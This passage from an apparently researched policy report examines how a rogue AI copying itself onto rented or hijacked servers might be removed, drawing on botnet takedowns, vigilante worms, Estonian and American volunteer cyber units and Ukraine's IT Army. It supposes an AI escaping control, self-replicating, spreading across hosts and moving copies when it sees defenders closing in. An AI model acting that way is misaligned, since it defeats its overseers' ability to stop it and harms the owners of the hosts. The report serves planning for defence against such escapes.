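| June 2026 | Amadey and StealC, two malware families | US civil case under organised-crime law | Disruption of more than 200 command servers |

In these cases, the court gives Microsoft authority mainly over domains and servers, not victims' computers. Microsoft can cut an infected computer off from its controller, but the malware stays until the owner or someone acting for the owner removes it. Microsoft passes information to internet providers so they can help their customers.

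RedVDS is probably the most useful precedent for an AI on rented cloud capacity. Microsoft went to a British court because a British provider hosted the service, according to Computer Weekly's *Microsoft DCU uses UK courts to hunt down cyber criminals*. The developer of a stolen model could try something similar against a hosting company that refused to act. The developer would have an obvious injury, but a volunteer who had lost nothing would find it harder to show they were entitled to sue.

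Operators often register new domains after losing old ones, so courts sometimes appoint a monitor who can approve further seizures without a new lawsuit. In a case against a Chinese espionage group, that arrangement began with a court order in 2021 and lasted until June 2025.

### The No-IP seizure

A court order does not prevent mistakes. In June 2014 Microsoft persuaded a federal court in Nevada to give it control of more than 20 domains belonging to No-IP, a service run by Vitalwerks. No-IP gives a computer a fixed name even when its internet address changes, so people can reach a home camera or a small server from elsewhere. Criminals also used it to control two families of malware. The court issued the order without first hearing from Vitalwerks.

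Microsoft had identified more than 18,000 malicious names under these domains. It planned to block those and let all other traffic through, but its servers failed to handle the legitimate requests. No-IP said about four million names and 1.8 million customers lost service. Microsoft attributed the outage to a technical error and said it affected "some" customers.

Microsoft said it had restored service within about a day, but No-IP replied that many customers were still offline. By both companies' figures, fewer than one in 200 of the names was malicious. No-IP complained that Microsoft had never contacted it before going to court and said it would have blocked the malicious names itself if asked.

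Microsoft returned the domains within days and later accepted, in a settlement, that Vitalwerks had not knowingly helped the criminals. An operation against a cloud company that unknowingly hosted a rogue AI could go wrong in the same way, since most of its customers would have nothing to do with the AI. The company would also know far better than an outsider which machines it could safely switch off.

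### Takedowns by agreement

The Conficker Working Group achieved a good deal without a court order. Conficker was a worm, a program that spreads from computer to computer by itself, and it infected millions of Windows machines from late 2008. Every day, each infected machine calculated a new list of domain names and tried to contact them for instructions. The operator could take control by registering just one of those names. Researchers worked out the formula and started registering the names first.

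In February 2009 Microsoft announced a formal coalition with security companies, domain registries and ICANN, the organisation that coordinates the domain-name system. The worm's operator then released a version that generated 50,000 domain names a day under more than 100 endings, from .com to those of small countries. Members of the coalition persuaded registries around the world to block the names or reserve them for defenders.

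None of this required special legal powers. Anyone could buy an unregistered domain name, and the registries were managing their own domains. The group had no authority over the infected computers and did not enter them. In its own review, funded by the US Department of Homeland Security, the group concluded that it had kept the operator from using the botnet but had failed to get the infected machines cleaned.

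Two takedowns by the American security company CrowdStrike in 2026 involved more cooperation. One, in May, targeted Glassworm, a botnet that infected software developers' computers. Its operators could send instructions through four channels: entries on a blockchain (a public ledger that is hard to erase), the file-sharing network BitTorrent, event titles in Google Calendar, and ordinary rented servers. Infected computers could use any channel that still worked, so CrowdStrike, Google and Shadowserver disrupted all four at once.

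CrowdStrike's *Disrupting Glassworm* (2026) mentions no court order. It praises operations that do not require "years of judicial process", although it also credits law-enforcement authority as part of the approach. Google needed no order to remove events from its own calendar service. CrowdStrike does not explain how it disrupted the blockchain channel or what legal authority it had to do so.

The August operation is more relevant to rogue AI because its target, the Sality botnet, had no central command server. Infected computers passed instructions directly to one another. Each kept a list of other infected machines and checked every 40 minutes whether they were still online. *Dogged Russia-based botnet dismantled after 23-year run* (Kapko, 2026) reports that Sality had infected more than 11 million devices over 23 years and that about 15,000 were still active.

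CrowdStrike's *Peer Pressure* (2026) describes how the company used this design against the botnet. Sality accepted any reachable machine that answered correctly, without verifying who ran it, so CrowdStrike could join. The company then made infected computers replace the real machines on their lists with its own sinkholes. Many infected computers were behind firewalls that blocked contact from outside, so CrowdStrike cleared their lists when they next contacted a sinkhole. The operator could no longer reach any of them.

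The law here is less clear than for a domain seizure. Changing those lists altered data on strangers' computers, which looks closer to the CFAA's damage offence than redirecting a domain name does. The Justice Department's *Sality Malware Disrupted in International Cyber Takedown* shows that CrowdStrike acted with the department and the FBI, but neither the department nor CrowdStrike identifies the legal authority for that part of the operation. A volunteer who copied the technique without official partners could not assume that prosecutors would overlook it.

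### Two clean-ups that nobody authorised

In August 2003 someone released Welchia, a worm that entered Windows computers through the same flaw as the Blaster worm, deleted Blaster, and tried to download Microsoft's patch for the flaw. It also contained an instruction to delete itself in 2004. Nobody has publicly confirmed who wrote it, so the only evidence of the author's intentions is the code, which suggests an attempt to help.

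Welchia nevertheless sent out so many test messages in search of new computers that it clogged networks. Air Canada had trouble checking in passengers, and the US Navy and Marine Corps' internal network slowed badly. In September the worm got into the State Department's network, and the system for checking visa applicants went down for several hours. The worm also restarted computers to finish installing the repair, whatever their owners were using them for. Unlike the FBI's PlugX command, which went only to computers that already had PlugX, Welchia had to spread to machines that might never have had Blaster.

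BrickerBot, which the security company Radware reported in April 2017, deliberately damaged cameras, routers and other connected devices that still had factory passwords. It logged in to them, overwrote their storage and cut their connections. Many needed repair or replacement. Its author, who used the name "Janit0r", said the aim was to remove insecure devices before criminals could use them in botnets such as Mirai, which had caused large outages in 2016.

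There is good evidence that BrickerBot attacked devices. Radware recorded 1,895 attempts in four days against its decoy device. The number of devices BrickerBot destroyed is much less certain. Its author claimed more than two million by April 2017 and more than ten million on retiring that December, but nobody else could count them.

BrickerBot may have caused some documented outages. In April 2017, customers of Sierra Tel, a small Californian internet provider, lost service when an attack disabled their modems, and repairs took nearly two weeks. BrickerBot's author claimed to have been active on the company's network, but that does not prove BrickerBot caused the whole outage. For those customers, the clean-up was worse than the infection it was meant to stop, because an infected modem usually still works.

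Both authors acted without the owners' consent and without the kind of testing, supervision or contact with owners that the FBI's warrants involved. A volunteer who released a program to hunt for copies of a rogue AI would face the same problem as Welchia's author. The program would have to break into computers to check whether the AI was there, and any errors in it would spread with it.

### Where a rogue AI differs from a botnet

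The agents that attacked Hugging Face depended on a model running on OpenAI's servers, much as a traditional botnet depends on its command servers. Officials could deal with the servers behind other agents of this type much as they deal with command servers. Krebs on Security (2026) reported in March that American investigators had executed seizure warrants for domains and virtual servers behind four botnets, which together had compromised more than three million devices.

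A self-sufficient copy of a rogue AI runs entirely on its own host and can choose its next step without contacting anyone. Seizing a domain might separate it from other copies or from a human accomplice, but it would keep working. Ordinary malware can also work without outside contact, to a limited extent. CrowdStrike warns that programs Sality had already installed remain active on infected computers. One of them needs no new instructions to replace the cryptocurrency addresses that victims copy with the criminal's own.

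Deleting the copy would therefore be more useful than isolating it, but the FBI's methods may not work on an AI. PlugX already contained a self-delete command, and the Exchange shells accepted commands from anyone with the password. An AI copy might have no equivalent, in which case officials would need the host's help or another way into the machine.

Time is also a bigger problem with a rogue AI than with a botnet. The FBI spent more than four months sending the PlugX command and kept the operation secret so that the hackers would not adapt. Sality's operator could not easily update the part of the software that CrowdStrike attacked, which had barely changed in 20 years. A capable AI might notice that other copies were disappearing and change its methods within hours, or copy itself faster than anyone could remove it. Finding the infected machines and testing a safe command would probably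 cause more delay than the courts, since the agent in the PlugX case swore the affidavit by telephone.

In other ways an AI could be an easier target than a botnet. The routers and cameras that make up many botnets lack the processing power and memory to run a large model. The most capable copies would probably be in data centres, so there would be fewer hosts to find, and a professional operator can switch off a machine without a warrant. This advantage is smaller for models that can run on an ordinary computer, and it disappears if the data centre's owner wants to keep the AI running.

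## Estonia's Cyber Defence Unit and the American state cyber corps

A data-centre company can usually remove a rogue AI from its own machines, but a school or small town whose server the AI has hijacked may have nobody on staff who could find it. Estonia and several American states keep volunteers for such emergencies. Most have ordinary jobs in computing. The state vets them beforehand and can send them to an organisation under attack. They work on systems whose owners want them there, unlike the volunteers who attack Russian targets for Ukraine.

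### From the 2007 attacks to a permanent unit

In spring 2007, during riots in Tallinn over the removal of a Soviet war memorial, attackers flooded the websites of Estonian ministries, banks and newspapers with traffic. The people who defended those sites already knew one another. Estonian banks had cooperated on secure online services since 1996, and in 2006 the largest banks and telecoms companies had signed a security agreement with a government ministry. Kaska, Osula and Stinissen (2013), in *The Cyber Defence Unit of the Estonian Defence League*, report that observers generally saw this cooperation as a major reason Estonia coped. They wrote their legal analysis for NATO's cyber defence centre in Tallinn at the request of the Estonian defence ministry, which wanted to encourage similar units abroad, but they discuss the unit's weaknesses openly.

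In September 2007 Ülo Jaaksoo, head of the Estonian software company Cybernetica, proposed turning the informal help into a "Cyber Defence League". He modelled it on the Defence League, an armed volunteer organisation that dates from 1918 and works under the Ministry of Defence. An informal network grew up inside the League, and the first cyber groups formed in Tallinn and Tartu in 2009. The government formally established the Cyber Defence Unit in January 2011. Since July 2024 the unit has had the same rank as the League's territorial districts. The League now counts it among its 16 regional units, although it has no territory.

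The unit's size is hard to establish. The Estonian Defence League's *General info* gives about 18,000 members for the whole League, up from nearly 14,000 in 2013, but the League did not publish a separate figure for the cyber unit in 2013. The unit sought a core of skilled specialists rather than a mass membership.

Its routine work is training. Members have taken part in international cyber defence exercises and run security seminars for government institutions. They have also supplied malware screening for school computers and helped install and test Estonia's electronic voting system.

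### Who may join

The unit's legal basis is *The Estonian Defence League Act* (2013), which Estonia's parliament, the Riigikogu, has amended many times. Active members must be Estonian citizens aged 18 or over. Foreigners can join as "supporting members", but the League cannot use supporting members when an authority calls it in to help with cyber security.

The Defence League Act bars several groups from joining, including anyone with an unexpired conviction for an intentional crime of the most serious class and anyone who knowingly gave false information when applying. Since July 2024 the League must also refuse applicants who have cooperated with a foreign intelligence service or acted against Estonia's security. It may refuse an applicant who is a suspect in a criminal case.

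According to Kaska and colleagues, the cyber unit also requires a background check and recommendations from two existing members, who take moral responsibility for the candidate. Applicants need experience in information security or a related field, which can include law or policy. Kaska and colleagues also objected that the League's health rules, written for soldiers, might keep out suitable computer experts. That barrier now looks lower, since a valid driving licence is enough to prove that a member has had the necessary medical examination.

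A defence ministry memorandum, Põllumäe's *Vabariigi Valitsuse määruse „Vabariigi Valitsuse 10. oktoobri 2013. a määruse nr 151* (2024), proposed a clearer order for the checks:

1. The local subunit receives the application and passes it to the League's headquarters.
2. Headquarters checks the applicant's personal data.
3. The subunit's board may interview the applicant, and recommends acceptance or refusal by consensus.
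4. The head of the unit decides within 60 days of receiving the complete application.

Someone who offered to help after a rogue AI had started spreading might therefore not be vetted in time. A security clearance, which some government systems require, took three months or more in 2013. Kaska and colleagues suggested clearing a group of members in advance. Vetting matters more with a rogue AI because a volunteer sent to remove a copy could probably steal its weights.

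### Who can call the unit out

In peacetime the volunteers cannot deploy themselves. Under the Defence League Act, an authority may invite the League to help ensure cyber security "under the direction of a competent authority", following a procedure set by government regulation. Kaska and colleagues worked from a 2013 draft of that regulation. The authority most likely to ask was the State Information System's Authority, which coordinates responses to security incidents in Estonian networks. Bodies responsible for internal security, such as the police, could also ask. A private company had to request help through one of these authorities.

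The draft required that the authority be unable to do the job in time and that there be no other means of doing it. The authority's request, normally in writing, would explain the purpose, the planned tasks and the likely duration. The Commander of the Defence League would then decide, weighing the urgency of the threat and the danger to life and property against the cost and the availability of members with the right skills.

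When an authority requests their help, the volunteers work under a superior from the League, who answers to someone the authority appoints. In ordinary times, the head of the cyber unit reports to the Commander of the Defence League, who reports directly to the Commander of the Defence Forces.

A volunteer may decline a duty for a good reason without punishment, but must follow lawful orders after starting one. The League must record each duty in writing beforehand, or as soon as possible if the situation is urgent. That record would help a volunteer who later had to show that a deletion was authorised.

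The League can do some work without a call-out. Kaska and colleagues argue that preventive help, such as testing a public system before anyone attacks it, can count as one of the League's core tasks, which it may take on by agreement with the system's owner.

### What the volunteers may touch

The 2013 draft covered work to keep computer services running or to deter threats to them. Volunteers could monitor data, analyse malware, test security and reduce threats. The draft did not restrict this help to government systems, so a private hospital or electricity company could also receive it.

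An owner might still hesitate to let the volunteers in. Kaska and colleagues found that the volunteers had no specific legal duty to keep a company's information confidential, and that an emergency might leave no time to negotiate a non-disclosure agreement. They suggested creating such a duty. It would also help with a rogue AI, because a volunteer looking for one might have to read most of what a company keeps on its servers.

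The Defence League Act gives the unit no power of its own to operate on an adversary's servers. The peacetime tasks it lists for the League do not include entering or disrupting them, and only a law can extend the League's rights. Kaska and colleagues write that the unit monitors its members to make sure they do not engage in offensive activity. An amendment that took effect in February 2026 left the League's cyber-security task unchanged.

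Since July 2024, the League has had the powers of whichever authority invites it, but only within the task it was invited to do. If that authority could lawfully enter a server, the volunteers helping it probably could too. Since 2019, the Defence Forces have also been able to invite the League, with its consent, to take part in the military defence of the state. Volunteers might in theory join a military cyber operation that way, but the Act does not mention such operations. Removing a rogue AI would also be hard to describe as military defence unless another state was using the AI against Estonia.

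Membership would not protect a volunteer who broke into a stranger's server on a commander's orders. Members may refuse an order to commit an offence, and if they obey it, they and the person who gave it are both liable.

### Who pays for injury and damage

The Defence League Act deals with injury to volunteers in more detail than with damage to other people's computers.

| What happens | Who pays |
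| --- | --- |
| An accident or attack during a cyber call-out leaves a volunteer unable to work | The state, through a lump sum; the League covers treatment up to a limit |
| A volunteer is injured while doing preventive security work as a core task | The volunteer has no right to either payment |
| A volunteer negligently damages the League's property | The volunteer, up to six times the average monthly salary |
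| A volunteer deliberately damages the League's property | The volunteer, in full |
| A volunteer damages an outsider's system | Not settled; the outsider keeps the right to claim damages |

The last row matters most for a rogue AI. Whoever gives an order is liable for its consequences, so a volunteer who follows a lawful order has some protection. But the Act does not restrict claims by third parties, and Kaska and colleagues left open what remedies third parties should have, as a question for future study. If volunteers deleted a copy of the AI from a shared server and took down another customer's website, it would be unclear who had to pay.

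### Readiness in a real emergency

The evidence on the unit's performance comes mostly from training and preventive work. Kaska and colleagues describe no call-out in a major attack. By 2013, Estonia had also never used its separate power to call on the League in a declared state of emergency. The unit may still be effective, since good preparation may prevent some emergencies, but its ability to handle a large one is mostly unproven.

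The unit's main weakness is probably the availability of its members. The most skilled often have demanding jobs at banks, telecoms companies and public agencies, where a large attack would give them urgent work. The government could sign agreements with their employers, but Kaska and colleagues expected employers to insist on an exception for unforeseeable crises, which is when the unit would need its members. Parliament has since raised the limit on unpaid leave for such duties from ten days a year in 2013 to 30, and the League may compensate members, but longer leave does not solve the problem if the employer is also under attack.

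The unit may be more useful as a network of people who know and trust one another. An Estonian specialist who had trained with a hospital's security manager could phone that manager instead of writing to a public inbox as OpenAI did after the Medicare breach.

### Michigan and Ohio

Michigan set up its Cyber Civilian Corps in 2013. At first the volunteers could deploy only if the governor declared a state of emergency. No governor declared one over a cyber attack, so the corps trained for years without deploying.

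Michigan's Cyber Civilian Corps Act of 2017 lowered the threshold for deploying volunteers. A local government, school, non-profit or business can now ask the state's technology department for help with an incident, and the department decides whether to send anyone. Each volunteer must pass a background check, sign an agreement with the department and accept each deployment in writing. A deployment lasts seven days unless the paperwork sets a different period. The department can deploy volunteers only at the victim's request, so every deployment has the victim's consent.

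Michigan's liability rules are almost the reverse of Estonia's. A volunteer on a deployment is immune from civil claims for injury or damage if they reasonably believed they were acting within their authority, were not grossly negligent and did not seriously breach their agreement. The state is immune as well, so a town might recover nothing if a volunteer carelessly erased its records. Michigan also accepts no liability to volunteers who are injured, whereas Estonia would compensate them.

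A 2019 state law created the Ohio Cyber Reserve as part of Ohio's organised militia. It comes under the adjutant general, who also runs the Ohio National Guard. The governor can order members to active duty to protect government agencies and critical infrastructure, including election systems. Members train without pay, but on active duty the state pays them and they have the same right as soldiers to return to their civilian jobs. Pay and job protection make it easier to leave work in an emergency than Estonia's unpaid leave does. Because members belong to the militia, the state would generally support them if someone sued over work done within their orders.

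A governor's order determines who commands the reservists, but they still need the consent of whoever runs a town's network to enter it. A team of militia volunteers would not normally fall under the CFAA's exemption for police and intelligence work. State-law immunity from civil claims would not protect a Michigan volunteer from federal prosecution for hacking a server outside the deployment.

There is little public evidence about how often the two corps have deployed since Michigan changed its law, or how well those deployments went. Ohio may at least hear about more incidents, because since 30 September 2025 its local governments have had to report cyber incidents to the state's homeland security division within seven days. That deadline is short for government reporting but long for a rogue AI, since the agents that attacked Hugging Face spread across its servers within a day.

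### Helping a host evict a copy

Suppose a rogue AI has hijacked a server at a university in Tartu, and the university's two security staff cannot work out how it keeps coming back. The university asks the State Information System's Authority for help. The authority is dealing with dozens of other hosts, so it asks the Defence League for four volunteers. The university consents, and the volunteers examine the server, save the logs, delete the copy of the AI and close the route it used to return. This fits the existing Estonian model. A university in Michigan could ask the state's technology department for help directly.

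If the same volunteers found that the AI was also running on a rented server in Brazil, they could give its address to the hosting company and the Brazilian authorities, but they could not log in and delete the copy themselves. They also could not act against a private cluster in Estonia whose owner refused to shut it down, unless the authority directing them already had the power to do so.

Changing that would take new law, although Estonia might not need to rewrite the rules for its volunteers. The League acts under the powers of the body that invites it, so parliament could give a suitable authority the power to disable servers running a rogue AI, and the volunteers could then use that power. Parliament would also need to decide who compensates the owners of systems damaged by mistake. An Estonian law would not make it lawful to enter a server in Brazil, however. Michigan and Ohio have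 less room to make such a change because a state legislature cannot create exceptions to the CFAA.

A volunteer unit is also limited by its size. If copies of the AI spread to hundreds of hosts at once, the unit could help only a few of them directly. Its members might do more good by working out how to find and remove the AI on one server and then sending tested instructions to the other hosts.

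## The IT Army of Ukraine

On 26 February 2022, two days after Russia's full-scale invasion, Ukraine's minister of digital transformation, Mykhailo Fedorov, asked people with computer skills to join an "IT army". Anyone with the messaging app Telegram could take part, and nobody vetted the volunteers. They attacked computers without the owners' consent. Most of them flooded Russian websites with traffic from many machines at once, which is called a distributed denial-of-service (DDoS) attack.

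The war in Ukraine was the first in which organised civilians took part in cyber operations on a large scale, according to *Direct Causation in International Humanitarian Law* (2026). The war is therefore the best evidence of what a government could expect if it asked the public to attack servers running a rogue AI.

### From a minister's post to a target list

*The IT Army of Ukraine* (Soesanto, 2022), a study for the Swiss university ETH Zurich, reports that Ukrainian officials had discussed a volunteer cyber force for several years, partly because Estonia's Cyber Defence Unit had succeeded. Estonia's volunteers only defend and had years to organise, while Ukraine had no military cyber command and had to improvise. Yegor Aushev, a Ukrainian technology entrepreneur, proposed the volunteer force to Fedorov around the time of the invasion.

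In his first post, written in Ukrainian, Fedorov asked for designers, copywriters and marketers as well as programmers and security specialists. That afternoon the IT Army published its first task on its new Telegram channel, a list of 31 Russian banks, businesses and government websites, and encouraged subscribers to attack them by any means. Fedorov posted his appeal in English a few hours later.

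The channel's administrators chose most of the targets, but subscribers could suggest others. In April 2022 a member of the IT Army's chat group proposed EGAIS, the Russian government system that tracks alcohol production and sales. The IT Army made it a priority in early May, and the Russian newspaper Vedomosti reported that producers and distributors could not ship their goods because the system had failed.

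Other volunteer groups copied the target lists to their own channels, sometimes within minutes, and attacked targets of their own. This scattered the volunteers' efforts. In April the IT Army asked its supporters to concentrate on the same targets and not launch independent attacks.

Taking part required little skill. Some volunteers opened a web page that sent traffic to Russian sites for as long as it stayed open. One such page contained a number puzzle and did not tell players which sites they were attacking. Ukraine's digital ministry and parliament both endorsed that page. Other volunteers installed programs that fetched the latest targets automatically. According to the Kyiv Post, the organisers combine computing power from volunteers around the world into a botnet. These volunteers have agreed to take part, unlike the owners of most computers in a botnet, but they do not necessarily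 know what their machines are attacking.

The IT Army also had a smaller, hidden team, which Soesanto believes consisted largely of Ukrainian defence and intelligence staff. It began by defacing websites, moved on to espionage, and by May 2022 had carried out a destructive attack on a Russian video platform. *Ukraine's Counter-Hybrid Campaigns in Cyberspace* (2023), which covers the period to July 2023, also attributes DDoS attacks and destructive operations to the IT Army.

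### How many people took part

The Telegram channel peaked at 307,165 subscribers on 26 March 2022. Newspapers often gave this as the size of the IT Army, but subscribing did not commit anyone to an attack, and researchers and Russian officials could subscribe too. The chat group, where volunteers helped one another with technical problems, had only about 3,200 members in June. Russia's foreign ministry said that more than 65,000 people regularly took part in DDoS attacks, although it had an interest in making the foreign threat look large. Soesanto concluded that nobody, including the IT Army, knew the true number.

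By 10 June the channel had lost almost 48,000 subscribers. Soesanto suggests that the novelty had worn off, the tasks were repetitive, and the attacks were having little visible effect on the war.

### Measuring the effect

Vu, Thomas and colleagues (2022), in *Getting Bored of Cyberwar*, tested the popular belief that volunteer hackers were playing a major part in the war. They collected data from 1 January to 30 June 2022, so that they could compare the months before and after the invasion:

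- Nearly 358,000 reports of defaced websites, meaning sites whose pages an attacker had replaced with a message. The reports came from five archives where attackers display their successes. After removing duplicates and invalid reports, the researchers analysed 274,963.
- Records of 1.7 million DDoS attacks. Decoy servers around the world had recorded them when attackers tried to bounce traffic off the decoys towards a victim.
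- All 441 announcements on the IT Army's channel, with 57,757 replies.
- Interviews with a member of a Kurdish defacement team and a member of a Brazilian one. When the war began, the Kurdish team was the fourth most active against Russian sites and the Brazilian team the second most active against Ukrainian ones.

Attacks on Russia increased. Russian sites made up 0.60% of all defacements on the day before the invasion and 14.48% on the day itself. But the increase brought the day's total to only 209 Russian sites, and a single person defaced 178 of them in one wave. DDoS attacks rose about a week later and peaked on 6 March, with 1,137 Russian victims. Defacements fell back after about two weeks, and DDoS attacks after about a month.

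The researchers then checked whether attackers were hitting the IT Army's targets. The channel had promoted 3,845 targets, counting internet addresses and domain names separately. Only 59 of them (1.53%) appeared among the defaced sites, and none were defaced on the day the channel promoted them. DDoS attacks matched the list much more closely, hitting 707 of the 2,291 promoted internet addresses (30.86%) at some point.

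That 31% is a rough guide to the volunteers' activity and could be too high or too low. The decoys could not see traffic that volunteers' computers sent straight to a target, so the researchers must have missed some attacks. Some of the attacks they counted may have come from people unconnected with the IT Army, perhaps weeks before or after the channel listed the address. On the busiest day for matches, only 22 victims were on that day's list. An attack may also fail to take a site offline, and the researchers did not measure how many targets stayed down for long.

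The loss of interest is clearer. The channel posted 40 announcements on 27 February, but after two weeks it consistently posted fewer than ten a day. New attack instructions in May and June drew about a quarter of the response that the first set drew in March. The administrators also began repeating old targets, which suggests that they too were running out of ideas. *Yet Another Diminishing Spark* (Vu, Hutchings and Anderson, 2025) examined similar attacks in the Israel-Gaza conflict and again found a surge that faded within weeks, on a smaller scale.

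Soesanto thinks Western observers underestimated the IT Army by dismissing it as random volunteers making meaningless attacks. His argument rests largely on the work of the hidden team and the companies and programmers who supported it, which Vu and colleagues did not try to measure. Soesanto and Vu's group could both be right, since a large crowd of volunteers may have achieved little of lasting value while a small group of professionals did more.

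### The IT Army's own figures

Ukraine's digital ministry published much larger totals, reported in Babel's *The IT army attacked more than 4,200 Russian sites* and Ukrinform's *IT army attacks over 800 Russian websites in two weeks*. The table lists them alongside the researchers' counts.

| Period in 2022 | Source | What it counts | Number |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| To 23 May | Ministry, in Soesanto | Russian "resources" attacked | About 2,000 |
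| To 7 June | Soesanto | Targets | 662 |
| 26 February to 26 June | Ministry, in Babel | Russian resources attacked | More than 4,200 |
| 26 February to 30 June | Vu and colleagues | Addresses and domains promoted | 3,845 |
| 27 June to 10 July | Ministry, in Ukrinform | Russian websites attacked | More than 800 |

The ministry's total of 4,200 is close to the number of addresses and domains on the published lists, so it may mostly reflect what the IT Army told people to attack. It does not show that 4,200 sites went down. Soesanto's number may be lower partly because of a different counting method, since one organisation can have many addresses.

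The ministry also said that the attacks had stopped Russians from using online banking, applying to universities and obtaining government services. Some attacks caused disruption, as with the alcohol system, but most of these claims are hard to check.

### Activity in 2025 and 2026

The IT Army was still active in 2025, when it claimed responsibility for an outage at Lovit, a Russian internet provider. Lovit was the only provider in many new apartment complexes, so residents could not switch. The Record reported that the outage may also have affected hospitals, schools and kindergartens on the same network. A Russian security company said IT Army attacks had risen sharply over the previous year, with more of them aimed at regional telecoms companies. Public interest had faded by then, so the organisers seem to have learned to carry out more attacks with fewer people.

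There is less evidence for 2026. Beyeler and Chaugny (2026), in *Cyber Threat Landscape of the Russia Ukraine War*, counted fewer than 600 claimed attacks on Russian organisations and roughly 1,650 on Ukrainian ones between January 2025 and January 2026, but those totals cover every group. CNA's *Cyber attacks hit Russia, Ukraine after truce ends* (2026) shows that cyber attacks on both countries continued in November, but does not establish what part the IT Army played.

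### When a volunteer loses civilian protection

The law of armed conflict, also called international humanitarian law, forbids attacks on civilians unless they take a direct part in hostilities, and then only for as long as they do so. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes this law, published guidance in 2009 with three tests. A civilian's act counts as direct participation only if it meets all of them:

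1. **Harm.** The act is likely to harm a party's military operations or capacity, or to cause death, injury or destruction to people or objects protected from attack.
2. **Direct causation.** The act would cause that harm directly, either alone or as an integral part of a coordinated military operation.
3. **Link to the conflict.** The purpose of the act is to cause that harm in support of one party to the conflict and to the detriment of another. This depends on the act's objective purpose, not on what the person privately intends.

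A volunteer who disabled a Russian army communications system would probably meet all three tests. Flooding a food-delivery website would probably fail the first, because delaying deliveries does not weaken an army or destroy anything. The second test is difficult to apply to people who lend their computers to a shared attack, because one computer may make no noticeable difference but could still be an integral part of the larger operation.

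Volunteers can't rely on a narrow reading of these tests. The ICRC (2023) warned that cyber attacks on military or civilian targets can amount to direct participation in hostilities, and that the other side may treat a hacker as a participant. The volunteer then risks attack by cyber operation, bullet or missile, and the computers and networks they use may become military targets.

Civilian hackers also lack soldiers' immunity from prosecution for lawful acts of war, such as attacking a military base, and do not become prisoners of war if captured. A country that captures one can therefore prosecute them, even for an attack on a purely military target.

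### The Red Cross's eight rules

In October 2023 two ICRC advisers set out eight rules for civilian hackers in wartime. They did not create new law. In shortened form, the rules are:

1. Do not attack civilian objects, including companies and public services.
2. Do not use malware or other tools that spread automatically and damage military and civilian objects indiscriminately.
3. When planning an attack on a military target, do everything feasible to avoid or reduce harm to civilians.
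4. Do not carry out any cyber operation against medical or humanitarian facilities.
5. Do not attack things people need to survive, such as drinking-water systems, or things that could release dangerous forces, such as dams and nuclear power stations.
6. Do not threaten violence to spread terror among civilians.
7. Do not encourage or help others to break the law of war.
8. Follow the rules even if the enemy does not.

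The ICRC defines an "attack" as an operation that someone could reasonably expect to damage, disable or destroy an object, or to injure or kill people. Breaking into a system only to obtain information does not count. The third rule also applies during an operation, so a hacker who has got into a system but does not understand what the next step might do should stop.

According to *International Committee of the Red Cross rules of engagement for civilian hackers*, the IT Army replied that it would "make best efforts to follow the rules", even if this put it at a disadvantage. It added that it had already ruled out attacks on healthcare facilities.

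The IT Army's record gives reason to doubt that promise. It had regularly attacked banks, retailers and news sites, most of which look like civilian objects. In March 2022 its channel had also listed the website of a network of more than 10,000 Russian pharmacies. The attack on Lovit came after the promise. The provider may have had some military use, which could have made it a lawful target, but the volunteers would still have had to consider the hospitals and schools on its network.

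The ICRC also said that governments must not encourage civilians to break the law of war, and that a government may be held responsible for what volunteers do under its direction.

### Volunteers outside Ukraine

Many volunteers lived in countries that were not at war. The ICRC's advisers considered it obvious that civilian hackers must obey the law of the country they operate in. An invitation from a Ukrainian minister does not change that law. A volunteer in London who helped flood a Russian bank's website with traffic could still be breaking the Computer Misuse Act. The CFAA's exemption for American agencies would not cover an American helping a foreign government.

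Some people took part from abroad. Vu and colleagues mention a Czech university where hundreds of network users launched DDoS attacks on Russia in the week after the invasion. They also interviewed defacers, one of whom stopped for fear of arrest after the attacks received wide publicity.

Soesanto accuses Western governments of a double standard. They had criticised Russia for failing to stop nationalist volunteers who flooded Estonian websites with traffic in 2007, but said little about the IT Army's attacks on civilian sites. In May 2022, a cyber security conference in Poland gave awards to Fedorov and the IT Army. European authorities treat attacks by pro-Russian volunteers as crimes. According to The Moscow Times' *Pro-Russian Hacker Group Gamifies Cyberattacks on Europe With Crypto Rewards* (2026), they accuse the group NoName057(16) of attacking governments and banks with volunteers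 it recruits on Telegram and pays in cryptocurrency.

The main computer offences apply whether someone is helping a country resist an invasion or helping the invader, despite the strong moral difference. A foreign supporter of Ukraine who commits one therefore has to rely on prosecutors' sympathy. People who wanted to fight a rogue AI might receive similar sympathy, but they could lose it if they damaged a hospital's network.

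The IT Army's choice of partners created another risk. In early May 2022 its website listed one partner, IPStress, a service that sold DDoS attacks. On 31 May American authorities announced that they had seized its domain. They had probably begun investigating IPStress before the partnership, but a volunteer could easily have assumed that a partner of a government-backed group was legal.

### Ukraine's cyber forces bill

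Ukraine has since tried to create a legal basis for military cyber operations and for the civilians who help with them. A presidential decree of August 2021 had ordered the creation of cyber forces, and military cyber units have carried out attacks since February 2022. Parliament registered draft law No. 12349 on the Cyber Forces in December 2024.

The bill would set up a separate cyber branch of the armed forces. It would also create a reserve of civilian specialists who could join temporarily without taking on military status, according to NV's *Ukraine moves to form Cyber Forces within Armed Forces* (2025). Successful operations could earn rewards of more than one million hryvnias, sud.ua reports in *The Armed Forces of Ukraine Prepare to Create Cyber Forces*.

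Progress has been slow:

- On 9 October 2025 the bill passed its first reading with 255 votes.
- On 16 January 2026 Ukraine's National Security and Defense Council held a meeting with military, intelligence and parliamentary representatives to speed it up.
- On 26 February the General Staff announced that the text was ready for its second reading, as Interfax-Ukraine's *Draft law on CyberForces prepared for second reading* (2026) reports.
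- On 10 November it was still stuck in parliament, according to Таран (2026), in *Кібервійська України воюють без закону*, an opinion article by a Ukrainian serviceman.

Таран complains that parliament was moving faster on a bill for space forces, which did not yet exist. He writes that attacks by the army's cyber units caused Russia $220 million in direct losses and more than $1.5 billion in indirect losses in 2025. These are Ukrainian claims about military units, so they are weak evidence of what the IT Army's volunteers achieved.

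A reserve would give volunteers commanders and a clear place in Ukrainian law, much as Estonia's law does for its defensive unit. But it might not give them immunity or prisoner-of-war status under the law of war. These normally depend on belonging to the armed forces, and a reservist without military status might still count as a civilian.

### A public campaign against a rogue AI

A similar campaign against a rogue AI would have a serious practical flaw, because the AI could read the target list. Russian organisations responded to the IT Army's lists; according to the IT Army itself, important sites, including that of Sberbank, a large bank, added protection against DDoS attacks or blocked visitors from abroad. An AI that saw one of its servers on a list would learn that defenders had found that copy, and might copy itself elsewhere before the volunteers attacked.

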